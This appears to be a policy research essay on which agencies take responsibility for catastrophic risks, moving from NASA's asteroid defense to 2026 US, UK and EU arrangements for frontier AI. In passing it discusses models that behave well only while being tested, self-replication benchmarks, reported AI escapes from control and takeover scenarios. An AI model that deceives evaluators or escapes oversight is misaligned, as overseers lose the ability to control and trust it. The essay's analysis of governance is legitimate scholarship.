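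NASA then tested deflection directly. On September 26, 2022, it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters wide that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to the Earth. The effect on Dimorphos was easy to measure because astronomers could time its orbit by watching the pair dim as one body passed in front of the other. An orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes before the impact, and NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds. Two weeks later, it announced that the orbit was 32 minutes shorter, give or take two minutes. Later measurements put the change at about 33 minutes.

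DART is far better evidence of skill than a year without an asteroid impact, because Dimorphos's orbit would not have changed so suddenly without it. But it was a single test on one asteroid. Scientists estimated that debris flying off Dimorphos made the total push about 3.6 times as large as the spacecraft's impact alone would have produced, and a different kind of asteroid might shed much less debris. NASA also had years to prepare for a target whose orbit it already knew, so the test did not show that astronomers would find a real threat in time.

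### Did NASA choose the task?

NASA could take responsibility for a risk with no record of prevention partly because it could show progress on smaller parts of the problem. Astronomers can compare the number of asteroids they have found with estimates of how many exist, and they can check their forecasts against harmless impacts. In October 2008 they spotted a small asteroid and correctly predicted that it would enter the atmosphere over Sudan about 19 hours later.

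The search also resembled astronomy that NASA already supported, and no industry stood to lose from it. Until about 2010 it cost only a few million dollars a year. NASA also ran much less risk of public failure than FEMA, because a large impact was extremely unlikely during any official's career, while a major hurricane was almost certain.

These advantages made the task easier to accept, but NASA already had them in the early 1990s, when it was famous for its skill in space, and it still held back. Congress had to ask repeatedly before NASA committed to a search, and NASA resisted the 2005 target because of its cost. The idea that agencies claim new tasks from a position of strength therefore explains poorly how NASA's involvement began. The 2016 office looks more like a response to a reputational threat, since it followed the unexpected meteor at Chelyabinsk and the inspector general's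 criticism. But NASA's budget for the work had also grown about tenfold since 2009, and it may have created the office to manage the extra money.

NASA had more choice over deflecting asteroids than over searching for them. DART began as a proposal from scientists, many of them at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, and NASA decided to develop it. Congress seems to have made NASA start looking for asteroids, and the agency became more willing to take responsibility for the problem as it found ways to show that it could help.

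## What the theories predict for frontier AI

Carpenter and Maor built their theories by studying subjects such as forests, mail, medicines and banks, not frontier AI. Carpenter has since written about AI. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) and *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examine whether a regulator could require tests of AI models and block those that fail, as the FDA does with drugs, but they don't focus on which agency would want that role.

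Other writers have come closer. *Mapping the Rise of Bureaucratic AI Governance*, a 2026 conference paper, analyzes how ideology, authority and capacity shape US agencies' rules on AI, though reputation is not one of its three factors. davekasten draws on Wilson's account of bureaucracy to suggest that existing agencies might resist preparing for superintelligent programs. The predictions below therefore apply Carpenter's and Maor's ideas to a case neither had in mind, and either might disagree with the result.

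### Why every agency might avoid the task

The argument that agencies will avoid responsibility for preventing an AI catastrophe has four premises. First, agencies choose tasks partly by how those tasks will affect their reputation with their audiences. Second, an agency that accepts this responsibility invites those audiences to judge it by whether a catastrophe happens. Third, no agency can show that it can prevent one. Fourth, agencies that stay out receive little blame. If all four are true, each agency does better by leaving the task to another, so none volunteers, even if everyone in government agrees that some agency should do it.

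In the earlier numerical comparison, an agency that gets no credit for success needs an 85% chance of succeeding before it is worth claiming jurisdiction. Probably no agency could believe that its chances of preventing loss of control were that good.

A 2019 executive order told agencies to review their authority over AI, and White House guidance in 2020 required them to identify the relevant statutes. Only the Department of Health and Human Services appears to have answered in detail, according to the Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The other agencies' response fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because the order was about AI in general and agencies fail to answer such requests for many reasons.

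The premise that agencies weigh their audiences' beliefs is the best supported of the four. *Reputation and bureaucratic politics* (Rimkutė, 2022) reviews much of the research behind it. But that research is mostly about work agencies already have, and Presidents and legislators can overrule an agency's preferences. The premise therefore supports, at most, a prediction about what officials would like to do.

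### What an agency can show it does well

Expert assessments from 2025 and 2026 support the premise that no agency can show it would prevent a catastrophe. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot yet list the large-scale harms that frontier AI might cause, let alone give them probabilities. A drug regulator mostly worries about known injuries that doctors can detect and count, such as liver damage, but an AI regulator would also have to imagine injuries nobody has seen. People tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

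Governments also lack a plan for responding. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, write that "no one, in the public or private sector, is ready" for what is coming. They quote a report by RAND, a research organization that ran war games about loss of control and concluded that governments "lack a common framework to analyse and respond to" it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites similar findings from a safety report, including uncertainty about who is best placed to reduce which risks.

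Tests of AI models are less conclusive than drug trials. Carpenter and Ezell point out that red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, is biased toward dangers people have already imagined. Stress tests of financial firms before 2008 had the same weakness, since none included a large enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts, which a drug cannot do. Regulators also may not get the tests they order. Five years after the FDA approved its new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

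However, an agency can be good at testing models without being able to prevent a catastrophe, and its audiences can observe how well it tests. For example, it can publish a method for measuring whether a model helps people break into computer networks, and other laboratories can repeat the test. NASA earned trust in much the same way by finding asteroids and forecasting harmless impacts.

The FDA's history suggests that this kind of work can prepare an agency for a larger task. According to Carpenter, FDA officials developed much of the modern system for judging whether drugs work while enforcing a 1938 law on drug safety, before Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962. An AI agency could begin with a modest testing program and have methods ready if Congress later asked for more. But the FDA's methods took decades to mature, and an AI agency may not have that long.

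Regulators can also measure a stand-in for the result they care about. The FDA approves many cancer drugs because they shrink tumors, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. An AI agency might similarly measure how often a model gets around its safeguards. Researchers can eventually compare tumor growth with survival, but nobody could check before a catastrophe whether a good score on a loss-of-control test meant less danger.

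An agency can work on disasters without promising to stop them, as the US Treasury already does. Each year its Federal Insurance Office describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate their losses. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane exploding over data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. The office has collected such data 11 times, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. The wider program costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes.

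Such an exercise appeals to an agency worried about its reputation because people expect the exercise to produce a scenario and a set of estimates, which it can plainly do, rather than to prevent the attack. The estimates may be badly wrong, but no one will know unless something like the imagined attack happens.

### Narrowing the claim

An agency that cannot prevent a catastrophe can therefore still claim a part of the problem that suits it, as regulators of other risks routinely do. In 2018 Bernhard Url, the head of the European Food Safety Authority, wrote that representing the public's values was the role of politicians and "outside the responsibility" of scientific bodies like his. Rimkutė cites this as an example of risk regulators emphasizing the technical nature of their work.

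Suppose that an agency taking full responsibility for loss of control would have a 10% chance of success, with no credit if it succeeded and 40 units of blame if it failed. The expected value of claiming that responsibility is −36. Now suppose the agency claims only to test models for hacking skills, with an 80% chance of success, 5 units of credit for success and 10 of blame for failure. The expected value is 4 − 2 = 2. The agency should therefore claim the testing but not the wider responsibility for loss of control.

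A narrow claim is risky because audiences may not notice its limits. If people think of the tester as the government's AI safety agency, they will blame it for disasters it never promised to prevent. An agency that expects this has a reason to avoid even the testing, or to describe it in such technical terms that few people connect it with catastrophe.

### When bystanders get the blame

The premise that bystander agencies escape blame is probably the least secure of the four. It is plausible as long as nothing terrible has happened and several agencies could have acted. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* argues that a government cannot pass its public responsibility on to the companies that supply its technology, but angry citizens can blame "the government" without singling out any agency.

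An incident changes this by showing which agency's field the harm fell in. If criminals used AI to empty bank accounts, people would ask what the bank regulators had been doing. In April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve gathered leading banks to discuss the threats from Claude Mythos, a new AI model from Anthropic. If an AI system instead copied itself out of a laboratory and harmed no particular industry, it would be much less clear which agency had failed. Incidents therefore probably increase the blame on regulators of the industry that suffers, while agencies that ignore loss of control remain fairly safe from blame.

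Even those regulators may respond to blame with excuses instead of a claim, as Israel's banking regulator often did.

### Failures too large for a reputational penalty

The avoidance argument treats the threat of blame as a reason for agencies to stay out. The same threat might eventually push agencies to act, but it is too weak an incentive in the worst cases. An agency can lose no more than its whole reputation, so the penalty stops growing long before the harm does. Suppose an agency could cut the yearly chance of a disaster by one in a thousand. That reduction is worth $1 million a year to society if the disaster would cost $1 billion, and $10 billion a year if it would cost $10 trillion. Either disaster might ruin the agency, so its reputational reason to do the work is about the same in both cases.

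An agency would suffer no reputational penalty for failing to prevent a catastrophe that left nobody to assign blame. This weakens the argument that agencies will avoid the task, because any credit for looking active would make it worth claiming. But the agency would then have no reputational reason to check that its methods worked.

Blame may also come too late. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from, so a disaster that served as a warning would almost have to come from a much less capable system. This argument depends on disputed assumptions about how powerful such an AI would be and how it would behave. But if it is even partly right, agencies that wait for incidents will learn from systems much weaker than the most dangerous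 ones. Carpenter and Ezell, who generally favor learning by experiment, concede that the most severe risks may create conditions that are hard to escape.

### Where the two versions differ

One account holds that agencies claim jurisdiction over tasks they have the skill for, and the other that they claim it when they have reason to fear inaction. The accounts make different predictions when an agency meets only one of these conditions. A laboratory agency that is good at testing for biological dangers but under no pressure should come forward on the first account and wait on the second. An agency with no relevant skill that has just been through an alarming incident, or sees a rival moving to claim the task, should stay out on the first account and make a claim on the second.

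The order of events should help distinguish these explanations. If agencies claim tasks because of their strengths, an agency should hire specialists, publish its tests and persuade outsiders that the tests are sound before it announces that the task is its own. If agencies claim tasks in response to threats, the announcement should come within weeks of the incident or the rival's move, and the hiring should come later. An agency that announces a claim but never hires specialists is probably hedging.

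Maor's cases may overstate how readily agencies under threat would claim jurisdiction over frontier AI. The FDA claimed authority over human cloning even though, as Javitt and Hudson note, some critics thought it poorly suited to address the ethical and social questions involved. But the FDA could protect itself by refusing permission for cloning.

Refusing permission would protect an AI regulator less than it protects a drug regulator. A rejected drug usually goes unused, but Carpenter and Ezell explain that somebody could steal an AI model that a regulator had kept off the market. Users could make an approved model dangerous by altering it, and a developer might never tell the regulator that a model existed. Training can also create risks before anyone applies for approval. An agency with jurisdiction over AI could therefore fail even if it rejected every application, which makes claiming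 jurisdiction over AI riskier than claiming it over cloning.

The threat version also requires that audiences connect the agency with the problem. Regulators often keep quiet about matters outside their jurisdiction, and few people associate loss of control over AI with any long-established agency. The bodies most likely to feel threatened by an incident are the AI safety institutes, which Britain and then the United States, Japan, Canada and others set up to study and test advanced models. They have few other achievements to protect their reputations if people decide they missed the main danger.

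### Five predictions and what would count against them

Anyone making predictions in December 2026 already knows some of what agencies have done, so it is especially important to say in advance what evidence would count against each prediction.

1. Agencies will claim the parts of the problem closest to their existing skills, such as cyber, nuclear or biological risk, and leave loss of control alone.

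Agencies have dealt with more ordinary AI this way. The AI Now Institute, a research organization, notes that the Federal Trade Commission applied its rules against unfair and deceptive practices to AI, and that the FDA issued guidance on AI in medical devices. The prediction would be wrong if an agency with no AI specialists claimed jurisdiction over loss of control of AI on its own initiative, or if agencies with decades of experience in nuclear or biological security refused to examine how AI affects those dangers.

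The main alternative to the reputational explanation is that existing laws cover nuclear material and disease but not AI systems escaping control. Agencies need much less legal authority for research and voluntary testing than for binding rules, so these activities can separate the two explanations. If agencies with broad research powers avoid loss of control even in research and voluntary testing, the law can't be the whole reason.

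2. Claims will take forms in which an agency cannot easily fail in public, such as voluntary, advisory or classified work.

Secrecy reduces the blame for failure but also the credit for success, so it should appeal most to agencies that doubt their own abilities. In July 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the US government's evaluations had kept models off the market and then let them return, although "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release." Cato opposes vetting AI models in advance, so it has a reason to stress the faults of vetting, but standards that outsiders cannot see do fit the prediction.

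Officials may have better reasons for such secrecy. A detailed account of what made a model dangerous could help attackers, and a binding rule makes a lawsuit more likely. It would therefore help to check whether an agency also withholds harmless facts, such as how many models it tested and how long the tests took. The strongest evidence against the prediction would be an agency that chose to publish a threshold for loss-of-control risk, promised to act by a certain date if a model crossed it, and had the power to do so.

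3. Claims will follow alarming incidents or the moves of rival agencies.

Timing alone is poor evidence when incidents are common. If alarming incidents occur at random about once every two months, there is a 78% chance that at least one falls in the three months before a given claim, compared with about 12% if they occur once every two years. A researcher should therefore count only incidents in the agency's own field, choose the time limit beforehand, and check whether the agency's statements changed after the incident or just repeated older plans.

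This prediction comes from the threat version of the theory. It would be in doubt if agencies made most of their claims to jurisdiction in quiet periods, after building up their skills, or if neither a serious incident nor a rival's move led to a claim. An incident of AI escaping control would be the most useful test. If agencies claim jurisdiction from strength, those without the relevant skill would still not claim it after such an incident, whereas if they claim it under threat, at least one of the agencies facing blame would.

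4. Whatever remains, above all loss of control, will reach an agency by order or statute and not at the agency's own request.

Officials would refute this prediction if they campaigned for responsibility for loss of control, as Harvey Wiley did for the food and drug law, before the President or Congress proposed giving it to them. Budget requests, testimony and early drafts of orders would be the best places to look, because officials sometimes quietly suggest the instructions they later receive.

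An agency's behavior after it receives the task can also indicate whether it wanted it. An agency that didn't can be expected to redefine the task as something easier, assign few staff to it or ask to give it up, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did with the railroad plan. Asking for more money is ambiguous, since both an eager agency and an overwhelmed one would do so.

5. A body that holds the task without a strong reputation and varied supporters will lose the task or its independence.

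The Reclamation Service lost control of its spending after it performed badly, and even a popular FEMA lost much of its autonomy when politicians' priorities changed. A new AI body should be more vulnerable than either. Carpenter expects early AI regulation to be easier to reverse than drug regulation, because laboratories, professions and companies have not yet organized themselves around it. Few people outside a new agency would therefore suffer if it disappeared.

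Loss of independence should be defined by specific events, such as politicians dismissing the body's leaders over its findings, dropping part of its mission, or requiring their approval before it publishes results. The prediction would fail if a body with few outside supporters kept its task and its freedom to publish through a change of government. Researchers would have to measure its support beforehand, for instance by counting the independent groups that defended it at hearings. Otherwise, they could decide that any body that survived must have had a good reputation. They would also need to compare poorly supported bodies with well-supported ones. If a new President removes both kinds equally often, political control explains the losses better than reputation does.

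## How agencies have acted on frontier AI

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report their most powerful AI models to the Commerce Department. His order listed the ability to evade human control among the dangers that made a model worth reporting. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Most of the evidence about what agencies want comes from 2026. That April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved able to find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and the US government had to decide who would deal with models like it.

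### Hacking first

The main US policy on frontier AI fits the prediction that agencies would take up the dangers closest to their existing skills. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, requires three agencies to build a classified set of tests that measures how good AI models are at hacking. The agencies are the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

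The order gave Commerce a smaller role, although the department already ran a center for testing AI models. The three agencies must consult Commerce about the benchmark through NIST, its standards institute. But the order does not name Commerce among the bodies that the NSA's director must consult before designating a model.

A developer can choose to give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to hinder the American lead over China. The final order neither defines a covered frontier model nor provides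 new money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The tests cover only hacking. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary by Rosen and O'Brien from the think tank where they work, collects their colleagues' concerns about what the NSA might miss, including models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, models that speed up AI research on their own, and models that a company uses internally and never releases. The commentary also names loss of control, which the order does not mention, as a risk for which the government should be hiring specialists.

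The NSA's public statements about frontier models have stayed just as close to its usual work. In June it warned, with allied agencies, that AI was changing cyber risk, and in September it issued an advisory about Chinese companies copying American models (NSA, 2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, has likewise dealt with nuclear risk. It tested whether Anthropic's models could help people build nuclear weapons, and in 2025 it and Anthropic announced a filter for dangerous nuclear questions.

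A presidential memorandum of June 5 comes a little closer to addressing loss of control. The Congressional Research Service reports that it directs national security agencies to make sure the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This applies only to AI that the government uses, so it doesn't make anyone responsible for a model that escapes from a company.

A reputational theory explains this pattern. The NSA can find out fairly quickly whether a model can break into a test network, and it has decades of experience judging such attacks. It has no comparable expertise in loss of control.

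Presidential direction explains the pattern at least as well as reputation does. Trump's order followed an alarm about hacking, and almost any President would have given the problem to the government's best hackers. The Commerce Department is better evidence because its duties changed without a change in its skills. Under Biden, those duties covered models that might evade human control. In June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed the department's testing center toward demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The law is a weaker explanation, since a research center needs no special authority to study loss of control.

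Britain's AI Security Institute has studied loss of control over AI. In 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining money and renting computers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December found that success rates on self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute measured these skills without promising to stop a model from escaping. The British government had also set up the institute specifically to study frontier AI and hired specialists to do so, so loss of control was close to its expertise from the start.

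### Voluntary tests and secret results

Most of the US arrangements are voluntary or secret, which makes it hard for an agency to fail in public. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that a company can decline the testing program but not the "covered" label, which the NSA assigns using a benchmark the company cannot see or contest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside government can catch its errors.

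On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials had already told Commerce's testing center to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

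The government's influence over companies may go well beyond the published order. In an Axios article dated December 6, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on private conversations that had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. This alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. It is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime".

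The NSA responded two days later, saying that it "is not slowing down advances in technology" and is helping companies defend themselves against foreign spies (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

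Secrecy of this kind protects the NSA's reputation. If a model the agency had tested later helped criminals break into a hospital, outsiders could not find out which tests it had neglected to run. The denial also makes sense given the agency's audiences, which include a President who turned down a 90-day review because it might slow American companies. No agency under him would want to be known for slowing them.

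The secrecy and the voluntary approach have more ordinary explanations, though. The NSA keeps most of its work secret, and detailed test results could help attackers. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* gives a legal reason for the voluntary approach: no US statute yet authorizes a mandatory review. These explanations don't account for withholding the start date for testing, even though that date would hardly help a hacker. But the White House made that decision, so it is poor evidence of how the NSA thinks about its own reputation.

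The Commerce center seems to have preferred publicity. On May 5 it announced, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that the center took the announcement down within days because of what the Washington Post described as "sensitivity" at the White House. The center had a much shorter record than the NSA and presumably more reason to doubt itself, so the reputational argument implies that the center, rather than the NSA, should have wanted secrecy. It may have reasoned that a little-known body can earn a technical reputation only by letting people see its work.

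### Rivals and alarms

Maor's model predicts that agencies will claim authority after alarming news or a rival's move, and both occurred in the spring of 2026. Within weeks of the first reports about Mythos, officials were arguing over who would test such models. One person told Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku that the dispute was a "knife fight" (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). The national cyber director, who works in the White House, proposed a testing center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials resisted the plan, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

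After the fight, Commerce had only an advisory role. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The bureau used its existing power to control exports of sensitive technology. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned that foreign adversaries might get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute and that the administration later lifted the restrictions on access.

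The suspension resembles Maor's cases more than any other US action on frontier AI does. Commerce applied an old law to a new technology just after it had received alarming information and lost ground to a rival. Money is an unlikely motive, because the suspension brought Commerce none. The suspension was also binding and very public, which makes it an exception to the preference for voluntary or secret work.

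However, the tip about the models might have been reason enough to act. Controlling exports is the bureau's normal job, and a different part of the department runs the testing center that had lost the fight. Politics may also have played a part. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. The Brennan Center notes that the suspension raised questions about a link to this feud, though the administration's allies denied any link. Messages showing that bureau officials had discussed Commerce's reduced role before June 12 would strengthen the reputational explanation considerably.

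The date of the suspension is not enough to settle the question, because alarming news about AI was so frequent in 2026 that most claims of jurisdiction would have followed some of it by chance.

Reports of AI systems escaping control are a better test. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes growing public anxiety over such reports. In September, Trump responded by asking leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. No public record shows a federal agency claiming jurisdiction over loss of control in response to these reports.

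This counts against the threat version of the theory only if some agency expected to be blamed. The public may not have connected the escapes with any particular agency. Once the President had left the problem to the companies, an agency that claimed jurisdiction over it would also have contradicted him.

### Did anyone ask for the job?

The NSA clearly wanted the models, and was already testing Mythos before Trump signed the order. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event, "We want access to all the models". But he was mainly talking about obtaining AI for the NSA to use. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was testing Mythos on the defenses of US military networks and using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This interest in using the models doesn't show that the NSA wanted responsibility for deciding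 which ones were too dangerous to release.

Kosiba's "all" also covered more than the government's testing program did. The White House had told developers that the program would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and nobody can recall them after release, so a regulator mainly concerned about danger would have reason to want them included.

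The President gave the NSA the power to designate covered models, but it is uncertain whether the agency lobbied for it. The headline by Zakrzewski and colleagues describes spy agencies vying for influence, but their article calls the officials on that side national security aides, and the idea of an intelligence testing center came from the national cyber director. Defense One reports months of internal deliberation about the NSA's role but not what the agency argued for. The order gave the NSA no new money, which makes a budgetary motive less likely, although officials may have expected funds to follow.

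Trump assigned the coordination of AI policy in the same way. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", named for Trump's preferred term for AI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and will coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. The article lists other members from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, but none from Commerce. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees that agency.

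Some of the new work went to agencies with little relevant skill. The June order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, though the Brennan Center judges that the department lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget. If the Treasury had campaigned for the task, it would probably have requested funding for it.

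As of early December, no US agency was responsible for preventing loss of control of AI. The companies police themselves under the September pact. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, so he may still assign the task to someone. Clayton's group would be an obvious candidate.

In the European Union, the AI Act gave this task to the European Commission. The Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission's AI Office supervises them. A code of practice from July 2025, written to help companies comply, lists loss of control as one of four such risks. The Commission had not asked for this part of the law. The European Parliament and national governments added it to the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose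 models.

The European history fits the prediction that an order or statute will make agencies responsible for loss of control over AI. But the prediction is easy to satisfy, because binding power over a new risk nearly always comes from a legislature or a President. Even Harvey Wiley needed Congress to pass his food and drug law. The AI Office's officials also had no chance to show beforehand whether they wanted the task, because the Commission only set up the office in 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the law.

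### The testing center in Washington

The Commerce Department's AI testing center is the best test of whether a new body without a strong reputation will lose its task or its independence. The department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that regulators had used national security as a pretext for censorship and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By October 2026, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

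The center kept testing models through its first name change, and its published work included evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It had about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

Its leadership was less stable. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the administration pushed out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director.

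The order to stop publishing came in June, and in October the White House moved to take closer control of the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relies on a report by the news site The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce. But according to a Commerce official, Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, so the White House did not simply take it from an unwilling department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report to the White House informally.

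Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President might bring the center more attention and money. Both could be right, since an agency can gain influence while losing independence.

The center lost independence on two of the measures set out earlier, because politicians stopped it from publishing and narrowed its mission. They also removed a director, though Burns had not been there long enough to produce findings that might have offended them. But the center still has a role in testing models before release, according to Reuters, and it was one of the two bodies that the companies told about their progress on encryption.

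It is much harder to show that a weak reputation caused the loss. The center had supporters in both parties. On June 25 the House science committee voted unanimously to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd, also a Republican, described the center's experts as a trusted resource for America's top AI innovators and asked the White House to let them publish. OpenAI also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

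Carpenter could answer that these supporters were nothing like Wiley's coalition, since few voters have heard of CAISI. That is reasonable, but someone who saw only the list of supporters in June, which included a unanimous committee and a leading company, might well have predicted that the center would keep its freedom.

Better-established agencies also suffered. The Brennan Center reports that the administration cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and that the NSA went through a political purge of its leadership in 2025. Presidential control explains all these cases without reference to reputation. It explains less clearly why the NSA then received the most important new role while the Commerce center lost ground. The NSA's reputation for skill probably helped. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency able to test top models aggressively,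 and even Budd, defending the Commerce center, praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise".

### Legal power and technical skill in four bodies

The British institute has no legal power to license a model or order a company to hand one over, so it depends on companies' consent. It has built its standing by publishing evaluations and giving away Inspect, the software it uses to run them, which lets outsiders check and reuse its methods. This is a modest version of the conceptual power that Carpenter saw in the FDA's clinical trial phases. The institute continued to work and publish after a new party took power in 2024.

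Generous funding may explain much of this success, since a budget of around $80 million can pay for specialists the American center could not afford. So far the institute's technical reputation has brought it access to models but no power over them, so a company that dislikes its findings can refuse to share the next model. This gives the institute a reason to be tactful.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To use these powers well, the Office needs staff who can tell a sound safety test from one that only looks impressive. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, which would help, but it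 would still have to judge their advice and defend its decision in court.

An office in this position has some reason to concentrate on paperwork. It can easily prove that documents are missing, but claiming that a company has underestimated the risk of losing control of its AI could expose the office's own uncertainty. If its early cases are mostly about late or incomplete reports, that would suggest it is redefining its task as an easier one, although a new regulator might also sensibly start with its simplest cases.

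| Body | Legal power over frontier models | Technical reputation | Role in loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Designates covered models, but companies choose whether to give access | Very strong in hacking and code-breaking; outsiders cannot check its AI tests | No public role |
| CAISSI | None of its own; tests models by agreement | Good among AI companies and some legislators, but it no longer publishes | None assigned |
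| UK AI Security Institute | None; tests models by agreement | Strong, and based on published work | Studies and measures it |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate and restrict models, and seek fines | Still to be earned | Supervises companies' duty to assess and reduce it |

Of these four bodies, the EU's has the most legal power and the shortest technical record. Like the Reclamation Service, it fits poorly with the idea that politicians give power to agencies with good reputations. It may have this power because the EU is more willing than Britain or the United States to regulate companies by law. Four bodies under three governments are too few to separate the effect of reputation from that of political tradition.

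### Verdicts on the five predictions

1. The prediction that agencies would claim dangers close to their skills and leave loss of control alone is borne out in the United States. No agency without AI specialists claimed loss of control, and the NSA and the nuclear agency kept to what they knew. The British institute is a partial exception, since it studies loss of control but has not taken responsibility for preventing it. The American pattern may owe more to Trump's priorities than to the agencies' own caution.

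2. The prediction that claims would take voluntary, advisory or classified forms is also borne out for the United States, with Commerce's export-control order as the main exception. The proposed motive is in more doubt. The White House imposed much of the secrecy, and the testing center with the shorter record seems to have wanted to publish.

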